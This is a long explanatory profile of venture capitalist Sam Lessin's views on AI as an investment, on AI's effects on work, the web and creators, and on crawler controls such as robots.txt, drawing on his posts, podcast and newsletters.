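# Sam Lessin's views on AI investment, AI's social effects and AI governance

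## Who is Sam Lessin, and where does he publish his views?

Sam Lessin is an American venture capitalist and a general partner at Slow Ventures, which invests in very young companies. He worked at Facebook (now Meta) from 2010 to 2014, leaving as a vice president of product management. Since early 2023 he has argued in essays, posts and a weekly podcast that generative AI (software that produces text, images or code) is useful but a poor investment for most venture capital. He has no research background in AI, and he said "I'm not expert on this stuff" when he gave an opinion on training models with synthetic data in one podcast episode.

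### Career

Lessin graduated from Harvard in 2005 with a degree in Social Studies. Mark Zuckerberg was a classmate, and Lessin watched Facebook's early growth closely. Instead of joining the company, he spent two years as a consultant at Bain & Company. Podfriend, in its notes to his interview with the investor Joe Lonsdale, attributes that choice to "conventional status games". In 2007 he started Drop.io, a file-sharing service based in Brooklyn, and ran it until Facebook bought it in 2010.

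At Facebook he took over user profiles from Peter Deng, who later ran product work at OpenAI, and he also managed the identity and privacy teams. Sources differ on his rank. His profile at The Information, a subscription news site about the technology business, lists him as a vice president from 2010 to 2014. NFX's investor directory lists him as a director for those years and as a vice president only in 2014.

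After Facebook he co-founded Fin, which began as a personal-assistant service and later made software for measuring operations work. The Org's *Sam Lessin* dates the founding to May 2015. Lessin became a partner at Slow Ventures at about the same time. Some biographies, such as VCDir's *Sam Lessin*, call him a co-founder of the firm, but Schwartz (2024), in *Slow Ventures is raising $275 million across two new funds*, says Dave Morin founded it in 2009 and Lessin joined later. Lessin now runs Slow's investments with Kevin Colleran and Will Quist. In 2024 he ran for Harvard's Board of Overseers, one of the university's governing bodies, and lost despite Zuckerberg's endorsement.

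Slow is a mid-sized venture capital firm. It raised $220 million across two funds in 2019 and $325 million across two more in 2022, and in December 2024 it told regulators it was seeking another $275 million. It had backed more than 500 companies by late 2023, according to *Sam Lessin on AI investing* (Joshi, 2023).

### How a venture fund makes money

A venture fund is a pool of money with a limited life, usually about ten years. Limited partners, such as pension funds and university endowments, supply nearly all of the money, and general partners such as Lessin choose the investments. General partners typically earn an annual fee of about 2% of the fund, whether or not the investments succeed, plus about 20% of any profit. On a fund of $165 million, the larger of the two that Slow set out to raise in 2024, a 2% fee comes to $3.3 million a year. Because the fee grows with the size of the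 fund, a partner can earn a good living from a large fund that performs badly. TBPN Digest's *Sam Lessin* (2025) reports his argument that venture firms are burning money on AI because limited partners have more capital than they can place and general partners profit whatever happens.

Startups sell shares in stages. A seed round brings in the first or nearly first outside money, usually a few million dollars or less. Companies that make progress then hold larger rounds at higher prices, and each new issue of shares reduces earlier investors' percentage ownership. Many firms therefore raise a separate "opportunity fund" to buy more of the companies that are doing well. Lessin cares about the line between seed and later investing. On his podcast in August 2026, he recalled putting $3 million of Slow's money into Airtable, a maker of database software, for roughly 3.3% of the company, at a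 valuation of $90 million including the new cash. He called the deal "very rule-breaking for Slow at the time" because Airtable was already too far along.

Most seed investments return little or nothing. An investor can lose only the stake, but the possible gain has no limit, so a fund's returns depend on a handful of companies. If a $165 million fund buys 10% of a startup and later rounds reduce that holding to 5%, the startup must sell for $3.3 billion before the fund's share equals what its limited partners put in. A sale at $200 million might make the founders rich, but it would bring the fund only $10 million. Slow's best-known winner is Solana, a cryptocurrency. The firm reportedly paid $0.05 a coin, and when Schwartz wrote in December 2024 the price was near $215, about 4,300 times as much. A seed investor can therefore admire a technology and use it daily, yet decline to invest in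 it because it seems unlikely to produce new companies worth billions.

### Where he publishes

The oldest outlet for his opinions is *Modest Proposals*, a column at The Information, where his wife, Jessica Lessin, is founder and chief executive. His first piece, *Selfies, Emoji and the Economics of Communication*, explains a change in culture by something becoming easier to do, a form of reasoning that recurs throughout his later work on AI. He wrote that a person gains from posting something when its value to the audience, minus the audience's effort in taking it in, exceeds the effort of making it. He argued that phones had made pictures of faces quick to read and taking them required almost no effort, so people would soon share ten times as many selfies as anything else. He called the forecast "easily testable" and offered to bet on it.

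Lessin later moved from the column to shorter posts on The Information's subscriber forum, many of them also labelled *Modest Proposals*, and to "screenshot essays", short texts that he posts as images on X. He has self-published a book of these essays. He also hosted The Information's interview series *Modest Conversations*. In one episode, he and the publisher Tim O'Reilly discussed "runaway objective functions". An objective function is the measurable quantity that a system is built or trained to maximise. The worry they discussed, that systems maximise a number at the expense of what people want, is a familiar one in AI safety.

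His most regular platform since June 2023 has been *More or Less*, a weekly podcast that he hosts with Jessica Lessin, Dave Morin and Brit Morin, Dave's wife and co-founder of Offline Ventures. It had reached episode 164 by the end of August 2026. The Information's *More or Less Podcast* introduces the four as close friends who have debated Silicon Valley for 15 years. The tone is joking and profane, and Lessin exaggerates for effect, so a remark from the show is weaker evidence of a settled view than an essay is.

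Slow publishes a weekly newsletter, *Snailmail*, with short pieces by the partners. Lessin's contributions since August 2025 include "OpenAI is Playing Race To Becoming Too Big To Fail" and "The Only AI Questions That Matter for 2026". He also sends a personal weekly email. A mid-2024 issue, *Hearsay, Debates and Hacks*, describes a small product he had built to condense emails that people sent to it. The product used a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text. Lessin's slide deck on the state of venture capital attracted enough attention that the host Auren Hoffman built an interview around it, and SafeGraph published the transcript. Other long interviews include one with Joshi in November 2023 and Aleph's *Sam Lessin on What Entrepreneurs Don't Realize About VCs* (2024).

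X is the best source for when Lessin held a view, because every post is dated. On 1 February 2023 he wrote that AI was "great for big companies with existing distribution" but no opportunity for startups or their investors, and that he had been saying so "for weeks". He was therefore making this argument by January 2023, within about two months of ChatGPT's release.

### Interests that bear on his views

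Facebook made Lessin's career, and he remains loyal to it. In March 2025 he rated Meta the best placed for AI of the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres. In July 2026 he described Zuckerberg as one of the few leaders able to tell "the light side of the story" about AI. In Slow Ventures' *Sam Lessin on Social Media & Platforms*, he says he uses Threads, Meta's rival to X, "out of loyalty". A month later, discussing a settlement over children's use of Meta's services, he argued that limits on social media should apply equally to every company, and prefaced the point with "It's not a biased point." His reasoning may be sound in each case, but it benefits Meta, and he is a longtime friend of Zuckerberg. His biographies do not state whether he still owns Meta shares.

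Lessin also has a financial stake in crypto. He was an early personal investor in Bitcoin and a seed investor in Ripple Labs, and for Slow he was among the first backers of Solana, Algorand and Aleo. The firm's portfolio also includes Diem, the digital currency project that Facebook started. Crypto startups compete with AI startups for engineers and venture money, so Slow, which bought Solana at five cents, has reason to want some of that money to return to crypto.

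Slow also invests in AI, so Lessin has a stake in the technology even where he is sceptical of it. The Slow Ventures website lists investments in Otter, which the firm describes as an AI-powered voice translation app, and in companies that use software to automate medical phone calls or compliance checks. In February 2025 the firm also launched a $65 million fund to invest in online creators with about a million followers and $1 million in revenue, so Lessin profits if creators do well on an internet full of machine-made content.

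Seed investing is crowded, and contrary opinions help a firm of Slow's size get founders to remember its name. Slow rented a billboard on Highway 101, the main road through Silicon Valley, to tell drivers that venture capitalists were burning money on AI. It advertises its newsletter with the line "while other VC newsletters echo, we venture", and it presents its slow, selective style as the alternative to a venture "factory" built for speed and scale. The need to stand out gives Lessin a reason to state his position as sharply as he can, but it doesn't make him insincere, since he has held the same broad position for years.

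His marriage matters because he publishes at The Information, which has carried his commentary for more than a decade and jokingly lists him as an "intern". Publication there is little evidence that an independent editor found a piece persuasive. The site did disclose both the marriage and his Facebook job above his first column. Other outlets have disclosed less. Currier (2016), writing on an ethics blog, quoted a critic who complained that *The New York Times*, in running an opinion piece by Jessica Lessin, had told readers only that her husband "worked at Facebook for a brief period", although he had reported directly to Zuckerberg, who was reportedly in the couple's wedding party.

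### Limits of the record

The public record of what Lessin thought, and when, is incomplete because non-subscribers can read only the opening lines of many of his forum posts, and the index shows no dates. A post's subject sometimes indicates its date. One about buying Apple's headset "last week" must come from early 2024, when the device went on sale, and one on the collapse of Adobe's deal to buy Figma must come from about December 2023. His post comparing Sora, OpenAI's video app, to Truth Social closely matches a piece in *Snailmail* dated 16 October 2025. The post most relevant to his views on AI, "Why I Don't Personally 'Like' LLMs as Tech Even If They Work", mentions no event in its visible lines, but it appears directly below the Adobe post in a list that seems to run from newest to oldest, which suggests late 2023 or earlier.

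The Information's episode notes for the podcast use "we" for all four hosts, so readers can't tell from them who held which opinion. *More or Less Podcast*, part of an online archive of Lessin's work that Slow Ventures put up in 2026, credits quotations to him by name. It makes much more of his thinking available, but the transcripts are rough and sometimes name the wrong speaker. One passage under his name, from episode 162, runs together the host's thanks and the guests' replies. Two more, from episode 156, read like another host talking. In August 2026 Lessin told listeners about a similar machine error, in which his own automated system had advertised the show with a picture of Scott Belsky, an investor, beside a quotation from a different guest, Scott Stanford.

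The archive's dates need the same care. Most episodes are dated 4 March or 17 July 2026, evidently because someone uploaded them in bulk on those days. In episode 100, filed under March 2026, Lessin is unimpressed by that week's Google I/O, a conference Google holds in May. The dates match the show's weekly schedule only for three episodes in March 2026 and again from late July.

A single issue of *Snailmail* can include pieces by different authors. In *AI Is Not The Opportunity*, Quist argues that investors should look to the economic disruption that AI causes, which could easily be mistaken for Lessin's position. Some issues, including "Forget AGI. Intelligence is Cheap" from February 2026, carry only the firm's name, and it is unknown whether Lessin wrote that issue's dismissal of AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work).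 The partners also differ on details. Lessin wrote in August 2025 that a large codebase is "no longer" a moat, meaning a lasting advantage that stops competitors from copying a business. In *Deep Tech Isn't Your Get Out of Software Free Card*, from a 2026 issue by both men, his partner Yoni Rechtman wrote that code had never been a moat.

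## Why does he think AI is a poor venture investment?

Lessin expects AI to make a lot of money for companies that already have customers, but he thinks a startup that relies on someone else's model cannot keep competitors out for long. Venture funds have still paid high prices for such startups, which he attributes to the fees the funds earn. He made most of this argument in posts during 2023, collected it in a slide deck that October, and has since revised one important part of it.

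### A technology that suits large companies

In "AI will bring zero platform disruption… don't kid yourself", a post on The Information's forum, Lessin called AI "cool tech" and a good reason to buy shares in big technology companies, because it would give more power to whoever already ran a large platform. He rejected the view, held by many investors in 2023, that AI was the next platform shift, a change like the arrival of the smartphone that would let newcomers overtake established firms. In another post on the same forum, he wrote that AI "slots too easily into existing company patterns" and leaves demand and distribution as they were.

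Lessin relies on the business scholar Clayton Christensen's distinction between sustaining and disruptive innovations. Sustaining innovations make existing companies better at what they do, while disruptive ones let newcomers displace those companies, often because adopting the innovation would damage their existing business. Lessin tells the two apart by how managers react. On Hoffman's podcast, World of DaaS, in late 2023, he said that executives greet a new technology with either "fuck yeah" or "oh shit", and that AI was plainly the first kind for every big company. Hoffman contrasted AI with cloud software, which let Salesforce and Workday take customers from firms that sold programs to run on customers' own machines, because those firms could not easily switch to renting their programs out online. Lessin called AI "just more cloud" and thought it did not require companies to make such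 a difficult switch.

Adobe was his favourite example. Design students learn its software, it already charges by subscription, and it has huge collections of images to work with. He argued that generating pictures from nothing is an impressive trick for a startup, but Adobe can add "generative fill", which paints in part of an image, to a program with a thousand other tools. He therefore expected Adobe itself, rather than a startup, to become the leading AI design company. In September 2023 he called Spotify's new translation feature a "perfect case study" of the same incumbent advantage, in a post preserved on Slow's archive page *Sam Lessin on Startups & Entrepreneurship*.

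Some of his evidence was thin. He told anyone who saw an opening for startups to look at BuzzFeed, a website known for light lists and quizzes, whose shares rose 307% in the week it announced that OpenAI's software would help write its content. A week's rise in the share price shows what investors hoped for, but it is little evidence of what BuzzFeed would earn. He also wrote, again on The Information's forum, that LLMs felt less like mobile phones than like AJAX, a set of programming methods that let web pages update without reloading. Everyone with a website had to work out how to use AJAX, but it did not change who owned the web. The comparison may still fit an ordinary company that rents a model to improve its product, but it greatly understated the importance of the companies that make the models.

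### No moat, and a high price

Lessin's central point in his deck "WTF VC – Fall 2023" was that a startup built on an LLM usually rents the same model as its competitors. The blog essay *Which tech companies are funded may be about to change* gives his two reasons for thinking such startups have no moat: much of the technology is open source, so anyone can copy it, and the products lack network effects, meaning that they do not become more useful as more people join. In his 2025 deck, as summarised by Confluence VC, Lessin concluded that most AI startups and their investors would "get crushed" by whoever had better distribution.

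In "Too expensive or too cheap", another post on The Information's forum, Lessin called generative AI "fools gold" and said that venture capital works only where a few million dollars of risky investment can decide the outcome. In his conversation with Hoffman, he argued that training the largest models takes more money than any venture firm has, so the biggest technology companies can outspend everyone else. A product that needs $5 million may be an excellent business, but plenty of people have $5 million, so an investor who offers it gets no bargain. Venture firms are eager to fund the companies in between, which need tens or hundreds of millions, but Lessin expected most of those companies to fail. In June 2024 he predicted that the winners from AI would be a handful of trillion-dollar companies and more than 10,000 small businesses, with nothing for "the middle".

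Crowding raises prices further. Firms that normally make large, late investments have moved into seed rounds, where a cheque of a few million dollars is so small to them that they have little reason to bargain. AI companies took 71% of the money in venture deals in the first quarter of 2025, according to PitchBook figures reported in Garfinkle's *In Q1 2025, AI commanded 71% of total VC deal value* (2025). Carta's *Inside the 2025 startup market* puts AI's share of US startup capital at 44%, based on startups that use Carta's software. *AI Startups Outpace the Market Again* (2025), by the law firm Fenwick, reports that nearly 30% of seed and Series A deals (the first large round after seed) involved AI startups in early 2025, up from 15% in 2021, and that investors in some sectors valued AI companies up to 150% above comparable ones. A premium that size is a mistake only if the companies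 fail to grow enough to justify it, and these figures don't show whether they will.

### Why funds buy anyway

Lessin's explanation begins with what he calls the venture "factory". Over the previous decade, each kind of fund came to specialise in one stage of a startup's growth. A fund bought shares in a company, helped it reach a standard target such as $1 million in yearly revenue, and relied on the next fund to pay more. The stock market was the final buyer. This system stopped working when public investors lost interest in small, fast-growing technology companies. It left behind companies that cover their costs but cannot list their shares or attract a buyer. Lessin calls these "zombie unicorns", according to TBPN Digest, a site of machine-written interview summaries.

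In Lessin's view, AI arrived when venture firms badly needed a new story. The 2023 deck called the enthusiasm "a narrative generated out of desperation", after excitement over the metaverse, crypto and on-demand services had faded. Partners collect fees on the money they manage, and junior investors build careers on deals years before anyone can tell whether those deals were good. Lessin told Hoffman that venture capital had turned from an investing business into an asset management business.

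These incentives could keep firms investing in overpriced companies for a long time. But they are not evidence that AI companies are overpriced, since a fund collects the same fee when it invests in the next Google. Lessin also has a financial interest in the argument. As a seed investor, he gains when founders raise less, because later rounds dilute his stake. He admitted to Hoffman that he was "talking my book".

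### What he told investors to buy

In 2023 he advised people buying listed shares to choose a basket he called MAAMAA: Meta, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Apple and Adobe. He left out the chipmaker Nvidia. He said he had "waffled" on it because he expected it to do well in the short term but had doubts about the longer run. According to a machine-written summary, in March 2025 he counted Nvidia among the winners he would have backed two years earlier, though he was less confident about it in his 2023 post.

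He gave seed investors different advice. In an email summarising the deck, archived as Slow Ventures' *The State of VC in 2023*, he told them to avoid the "killing fields" of AI companies and anything else that needed repeated funding. He preferred software for small businesses, franchise-like kits that turn employees into owners, online creators with devoted audiences, and niche software firms that could reach $1 billion on very little money. He also included crypto, in which he has a large stake, as one of the few fields that might still produce a platform able to displace the incumbents.

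Lessin thinks AI could still improve companies that are sound without it, which he calls "AI cherry on top" businesses. His example is Merit First, a hiring company he started with Joe Lonsdale that selects candidates by testing them. In *Why Sam Lessin Believes AI Isn't Disruptive*, Lonsdale describes its purpose as "taking merit to the extreme in corporate America". AI helps write the tests, discourage cheating and grade thousands of applicants, but investors are backing a new way of hiring.

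A second approach is to own the customers. TBPN Digest reports Lessin arguing that if a program greatly raises a customer's profit, the customer pays a subscription and keeps the rest of the gain. An investor with a strong technology may do better to buy such businesses and install it in them. Slow paid $400,000 for 10% of Teamshares, which buys very small companies for a few times their annual cash flow and uses software to manage many of them.

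### The billboard and Seth Rosenberg

Slow's billboard on Highway 101 showed a burning pile of money around a castle, with the line "AI is not your moat". By then Lessin had been arguing in public for about a year with Seth Rosenberg, an investor at the venture firm Greylock, and their dispute had spread to billboards. They debated on the technology talk show TBPN in March 2025. TBPN Digest's *Sam Lessin vs Seth Rosenberg* (2025), which covers the debate, is another machine summary, so it is more reliable for their arguments than for their exact words.

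Rosenberg accepted that AI would not kill the incumbents, but he argued that a startup does not have to beat them, because AI creates markets the incumbents do not yet occupy. The smartphone camera improved existing photography apps, but it also gave people something new to share, which led to Instagram, Snap and TikTok. AI now lets ordinary people make games, songs and software. A company built around one of these could gather its own community before the large platforms absorb the activity. He named the music generator Suno as a candidate.

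He found a second opening in work that companies still pay people to do. Banks and financial startups employ thousands of analysts for routine compliance checks, and a company he had backed was automating that work. Such a startup competes for money that now goes to salaries and outsourcing firms. Existing software vendors never received that money, so their hold on software customers protects them less. Rosenberg wanted founders who had spent years in a field such as law or compliance, knew how the work was done and were already trusted in it. Most would fail, but a venture fund can afford many failures if one company becomes enormous.

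Lessin replied that much professional work consists of accepting blame. A client hires an accountant partly to have someone answerable when the tax authority calls, so software that makes fewer errors may still not replace the accountant. He also thought that a company and all its rivals could switch from OpenAI's model to Anthropic's at almost no cost, so none of them would gain an advantage. The argument about blame works for accountants but not for Rosenberg's compliance case, where the bank keeps the responsibility and buys only the checking.

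Lessin and Rosenberg both thought that small companies using venture money to compete directly with the largest technology firms would lose, and Rosenberg conceded that AI-written sales emails might ruin email as a sales channel once everyone sent them. But Lessin considered the chance of a lasting AI-based startup so low that he would turn down almost every pitch, while Rosenberg thought the rare success large enough to justify a few chosen bets. Rosenberg had the stronger argument on venture arithmetic. Even mobile, which Lessin dismisses as "more internet", made fortunes for early investors in Instagram, although Facebook ended up owning the company.

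### Seed investments as call options

In 2026 Lessin moved towards Rosenberg's view. His essay *How to Price Out-Of-The-Money Seed Investment (Call Options)* treats a seed investment in AI as two purchases. One is an ordinary business, which an investor can judge by its team, product and customers. The other is a chance that the company becomes something "nobody can imagine today". He thinks the likely results are "bimodal", or clustered at two extremes: either the next model release wipes out the company, or the company wins a prize that its backers did not foresee. He estimates, without showing a calculation, that the remote chance accounts for 80% of the value of such an investment, while most investors set prices as if it did not exist.

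A call option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, called the strike price. It is out of the money when the share trades below that price. The buyer pays a small premium, which is the most they can lose, and gains heavily if the share soars. Lessin calls the size of the funding round the strike price, but the investor's cheque is more like the premium. The comparison still works, because its point is that a remote chance is worth buying only when it is cheap.

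An illustrative example shows how much the price matters. Suppose a fund invests $3 million at a valuation of $30 million. It gets 10% of the startup, and later share issues reduce that to 5%. If the startup sells for $3 billion, the fund receives $150 million, or 50 times its money. At a valuation of $100 million, the same cheque buys 3%, which falls to 1.5%, and the same sale brings in $45 million, or 15 times the money. Now give the startup a 2% chance of that sale and assume that it otherwise returns nothing:

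- at $30 million, the expected return is 0.02 × 50 = 1.0 times the investment, so the fund breaks even on average;
- at $100 million, it is 0.02 × 15 = 0.3 times, an average loss of 70%.

This example is a simplified version of the 2023 case against AI startups. The 2026 essay adds a small chance of a much larger outcome. If the startup also had a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming worth $300 billion, the expensive stake would, with the same dilution, return 1,500 times the money in that case. That would add 1.5 to the expected return and raise it to 1.8, making the investment a good one. If the chance is really one in ten thousand, the total is only 0.45 and the fund still loses. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart for a company with hardly any customers, so an investor who wants to justify a high price can always choose a probability that does so. Lessin guards against this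 by insisting on both a real business and a chance of a very large outcome, since he regards a weak team with a huge possible market as a lottery ticket.

The essay partly revises his 2023 position. He still thinks seed investors overpay, and he warns that if investors in the big laboratories take the largest gains, seed funds face "an absurdly high bar". In the Slow Ventures newsletter in January 2026, he still called 80% of the seed market "synthetic beta", meaning fully priced deals that offer an investor no edge. But he has dropped the rule to stay away. In 2023 he advised investors to keep an open mind about where the next $100 billion platform might appear, then added "probably NOT AI". By 2026 the possibility of such a company was his main reason for buying.

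### Anthropic and the rest of the market

Anthropic, a startup founded in 2021, is the largest piece of evidence against him. Evans (2026) reports in *31 June 2026* that it raised $65 billion from private investors in 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s opening bid* reported that it filed confidentially to go public soon afterwards. Each backer's return depends on its entry price and how much later rounds diluted its stake. A hypothetical investor who bought at a $5 billion valuation, far above any seed price, and then lost half the stake to dilution would hold shares worth, on paper, about 96 times the original investment at the $965 billion valuation.

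This disproves any blanket claim that AI is a bad venture bet. Lessin told Hoffman that "there will be exceptions to this framework", but a venture fund depends on exceptions for its returns. An investor who correctly rejects 99 bad companies and also rejects Anthropic has done worse than one who invested in all 100 at reasonable prices. Lessin was right that building the largest models would take more capital than venture firms had. In one of his 2026 letters, he mentions that Anthropic was paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month. But he was wrong to conclude that the incumbents would therefore win, because investors were willing to give a newcomer almost any sum.

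Demand for Anthropic's products grew just as quickly. Evans reports that its annualised revenue (the latest four weeks' revenue multiplied by 13) rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion by May 2026. In the second quarter it took in $11.6 billion, compared with about $6.7 billion for OpenAI, according to Tech Brew's *The frontier race upset*.

Most seed investors own nothing like this. A May 2026 headline in The Information read *Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*, which leaves 11% for all the other startups. That concentration fits Lessin's warning about companies built on other people's models. But revenue is not the same as an investor's return, and 11% of a fast-growing total can still support some very valuable companies. Seed funds raised in 2023 have until about 2033 to produce results, so his claim about ordinary seed investing in AI remains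 plausible but unproved.

### Falling prices and the missing moat

If models are interchangeable, competition should drive their prices down. Lessin thought this was already happening. In his early 2026 essay *Forget AGI. Intelligence is Cheap*, he wrote that the cost per token (the fragment of text suppliers charge for) kept dropping while the number of suppliers grew. Newcomer and Dotan (2026) reported in *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* that by June 2026 OpenAI was weighing price cuts under competitive pressure.

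Lessin asked in his essay whether intelligence keeps any value once it is abundant. For startups that rent a model, falling prices support his doubt, because their rivals' costs drop by the same amount as their own and no one gains a lasting lead.

The makers of the best models, by contrast, can charge a premium. A May 2026 headline in The Information, *Anthropic Flexes Pricing Power as Its Customers Willingly Eat the Cost*, describes a company that could charge more without losing business. One possible explanation, given in the newsletter issue that carries Quist's essay, is that buyers cannot tell when a $200 answer is better than a $20 one, so they choose the expensive option to be safe. If that is right, the premium should shrink as customers learn to tell the difference. But the newest models may be worth more to people with hard problems, in which case a laboratory can keep its premium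 as long as it stays ahead.

One of Lessin's reasons is that AI companies have difficulty staying ahead of their competitors. He said on *More or Less* that LLMs would resemble cloud computing, with several adequate suppliers and no single winner. When Anthropic overtook OpenAI in 2026, he wrote that the important fact was "that there is a race at all". A market in which the leader can lose its place within months does seem to have weak moats, but investors in both companies still made a great deal of money on paper.

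### What the incumbents are spending

Lessin's advice to buy the incumbents assumed that they could easily afford AI. In March 2025 he described Meta's spending on it as cheap insurance, large in dollars but small relative to the company's market value. In an episode of *More or Less* from about February 2026, he said that everyone except Apple was spending "hundreds of billions of dollars" on capital projects. Spending on that scale leaves companies with less cash for shareholders, at least until the new data centres earn money.

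He has also found it hard to say which incumbent would gain most. In early March 2025 he compared Google to Kodak, which invented the digital camera and was ruined by it, because AI answers threatened the search advertising that funded Google. By his own test, that made AI an "oh shit" technology for one of the companies in his basket. Eleven weeks later, after trying Google's new model on programming tasks, he said Google was winning the AI race, according to TBPN Digest. His August 2025 essay, *Simply Having a Large Codebase is No Longer a Moat*, raises a wider difficulty. It argues that AI lets small teams reproduce software that once took large companies years to write, and a technology that does this is not purely a sustaining one.

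Heavy spending does not make the shares a bad purchase if the data centres eventually pay for themselves. Lessin noted in one of his letters that by spring 2026 Alphabet was close to passing Nvidia in market value. But in the February episode he praised Apple for spending only a few billion dollars while its rivals "go have fun burning money", and those rivals make up most of the basket he recommended. His advice depends on the market continuing to believe in these companies' spending. In an episode from about early 2025, he said that startups could not compete with trillion-dollar companies for which AI spending was effectively free, but that it would stop being free if the market decided "we don't believe you anymore".

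## What does he expect AI to do to work, the web and creators?

### Programmers and their employers

In a 2023 post on The Information's forum, Lessin predicted that AI would "lock engineering employees into big companies" such as Microsoft and Google, "empowering capital and disempowering labor". He had no doubt that LLMs help programmers, since open-source projects supply a huge stock of example code with tests. But when a company trains an assistant on its own private code, an engineer who gets a lot done with that assistant cannot take it to another job. The engineer is then worth more to the current employer than to any other, so the employer has less need to offer a raise.

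The prediction fails if assistants that anyone can subscribe to are nearly as good as the private ones, and by 2025 Lessin was writing about the subscription kind. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, works on any code a programmer opens in it. A programmer who changes jobs can expect to find it, or something similar, at the new company.

His later essays weaken the argument further. In August 2025 Lessin advised startups to build simpler versions of bloated software, and told other readers to short (bet against) companies whose only protection was "engineering mass". In January 2026, Slow Ventures' newsletter ran the headline "$150K SaaS Killed In A Week". Lessin took the loss of that $150,000 contract for SaaS (software as a service, which customers rent by subscription) as a sign that AI was turning software into "a consumable commodity". But if outsiders can rebuild a company's product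 in a week, its engineers can leave and compete with it more easily than before. His 2023 and 2026 positions agree only that programmers lose bargaining power, in 2023 because they cannot leave and in 2026 because many more people can do their work. When code is easier to write, companies that own existing code also lose, so the gains go to companies with a hold on customers, which is his usual case for the incumbents.

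Investors seem to have shared his view of software for a while. In *Software is dead. Long live software*, Siew noted that software shares had fallen behind the S&P 500 over three months, with selloffs in Salesforce, Asana and DocuSign, and blamed fear of AI-written code. The falling share prices show that investors expect customers to leave, but they don't show that customers are leaving.

Lessin's habits suggest why many customers will stay. In 2026 he was making one or two working programs a week for his own use, but he had "zero interest" in fixing their security holes, keeping them online or helping other users. He wanted to hand over the code and pay someone to run it. A company that cancels a $150,000 subscription takes on all of that work, so maintaining and supporting software can stay expensive even if the price of writing it collapses.

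Employers disagreed in 2026 about what AI means for jobs. In Platformer's *This founder isn't hiring junior engineers anymore*, the startup founder Eugenia Kuyda called junior hires "completely unsustainable for a startup", because each one competes with what a single engineer can do with AI. Most of the other technology executives in the same interview series expected demand for engineers to grow, and the labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards told Platformer that much of the panic was overblown. Executives who sell AI have a reason to promise more jobs, and Kuyda's policy hurts beginners rather than the established engineers whom Lessin expected employers to trap. These opinions don't settle whether programmers have lost bargaining power, which would show in their pay and how often they change jobs.

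A few employees have become very rich. Lessin wrote in August 2025 about companies that deliberately pay one person billions. In a 2026 podcast episode archived by Slow Ventures, he said some Anthropic staff would be worth hundreds of millions of dollars "by accident", because their shares rose before they had a chance to sell. But the Anthropic staff grew rich as part-owners, which fits his view that the gains go to capital.

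### AI as the boss, and the loss of purpose

A stronger version of the argument about capital and labour does not depend on private code. According to TBPN Digest's *AI as Your Manager, Not Your Assistant* (2025), Lessin expects AI to manage people by assigning their work and monitoring the results. Companies that adopt such a system could fire, promote and reassign staff much faster than their rivals.

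He sees unreliability as the main obstacle. In Slow Ventures' mid-2025 letter, *Socialism Blowback + Hiring & Sourcing in Age of AI*, he said "the fundamental AI question" was what to do with an employee who is 80% reliable. Errors compound, so if a job has ten steps and each independently succeeds 80% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 11% of the time. A manager that unreliable would spread its mistakes to everyone who acted on its instructions. On *More or Less*, in about spring 2025, Lessin dismissed talk of AI agents "all over our lives" as marketing. By August 2026 he was giving a $500 advertising budget to his own automated system, the one that mixed up two of his guests.

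In *AI Is Not a Labor Crisis, It's a Meaning Crisis* (2026), Lessin also argued that AI breaks the link between effort and value, and that "People can endure unfairness, but not irrelevance." In his account, the promise that hard work would give one's children a better life had been weakening for decades as machines replaced muscle, degrees lost their value and the internet made everyone compare themselves with the whole world. He thinks the central task for policy may be to make people feel needed, "not just subsidized", and he expects small quasi-religious communities to supply some of the missing purpose. Hawkins (2026) replied in *When Work Becomes a Religion* that AI may expose "how much modern people have asked work to do for the soul", which suggests that part of the problem is relying on a job for meaning.

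The essay treats the distribution of money as the lesser problem because material life "may get better". Whether it gets better for most people depends on who receives the income from AI, and in 2023 Lessin thought the owners would. *AI Won't Seal a Permanent Underclass* is less bleak. In it, Lessin rejects the idea of a class with no way out, but expects AI to change the terms on which Americans can move up.

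### The end of the open web

In early 2023 Lessin wrote on The Information's forum that AI would soon finish off "the open public web". He called this sad, and said the web had been dying slowly for a very long time. He explained the mechanism most plainly in an episode of *More or Less* from about the beginning of 2026: anyone can now tell an AI system to read a set of websites and report back, and never visit them again. A site funded by advertising earns nothing from such a reader. Its owner can stop publishing or put the work behind a login, and either way the public has less to read.

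In another post on The Information's forum, Lessin turned this into a rule that businesses should never let anyone stand between them and their customers. Google and others offer cheap distribution, and in return they become the "front end", the part customers see. Lessin called this "a deal with a devil" because he thought the intermediary would eventually try to destroy the business behind it. His example from the AI era was Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. A coding assistant trained on those answers can give them to programmers who never open the site and so don't write new answers there.

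This advice is hard to follow, since a small publisher that refuses Google may be left with no readers. Lessin has also built his own intermediary, Lettermeme, which takes in other people's newsletters, sorts their arguments by theme and answers questions about them in a chat window. He says he has learned a lot from it, but a reader satisfied with the digest has less reason to open the originals.

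Lessin once expected copyright holders to force a change. In a post on The Information's forum, he compared LLMs to Napster, the music-sharing service of about 2000, as a product that gave users a taste of the future, ran on a "spectrum of stolen data" and was unsustainable because it paid rights holders nothing. By August 2026 he thought it was too late to protect what was already public. In an episode archived by Slow Ventures, he said the web had "all been scraped to hell" and wished *The New York Times* luck with its lawsuit. He concluded that only unique data would keep its value, such as private email, information that exists only offline, and new collections that companies pay people to create.

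### Robots.txt

In a post on The Information's forum from about March 2023, Lessin proposed a "major upgrade" to robots.txt as a remedy. Robots.txt is a text file in which a website's owner lists the parts of the site that particular crawlers should avoid. Crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, are supposed to read it first. For example, an entry naming GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, followed by "Disallow: /" asks it to stay away from every page.

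A robots.txt file can't stop a crawler, which can ignore it or give a false name, and a web server normally sends its pages to any program that requests them. According to *Robots.txt*, a history of the file, a developer named Koster proposed it in 1994 as "a method of guiding robots", and the people on his mailing list agreed to support it. This voluntary arrangement worked for most of the next 30 years. Pixel Envy's *When All You Have Is a Robots.txt Hammer* describes how it broke down at Perplexity, an AI search company that used an undeclared crawler name to summarise pages on sites that had blocked it. Perplexity's chief executive blamed an outside supplier and denied wrongdoing. To be certain of keeping a crawler out, a site has to refuse its requests or require a login.

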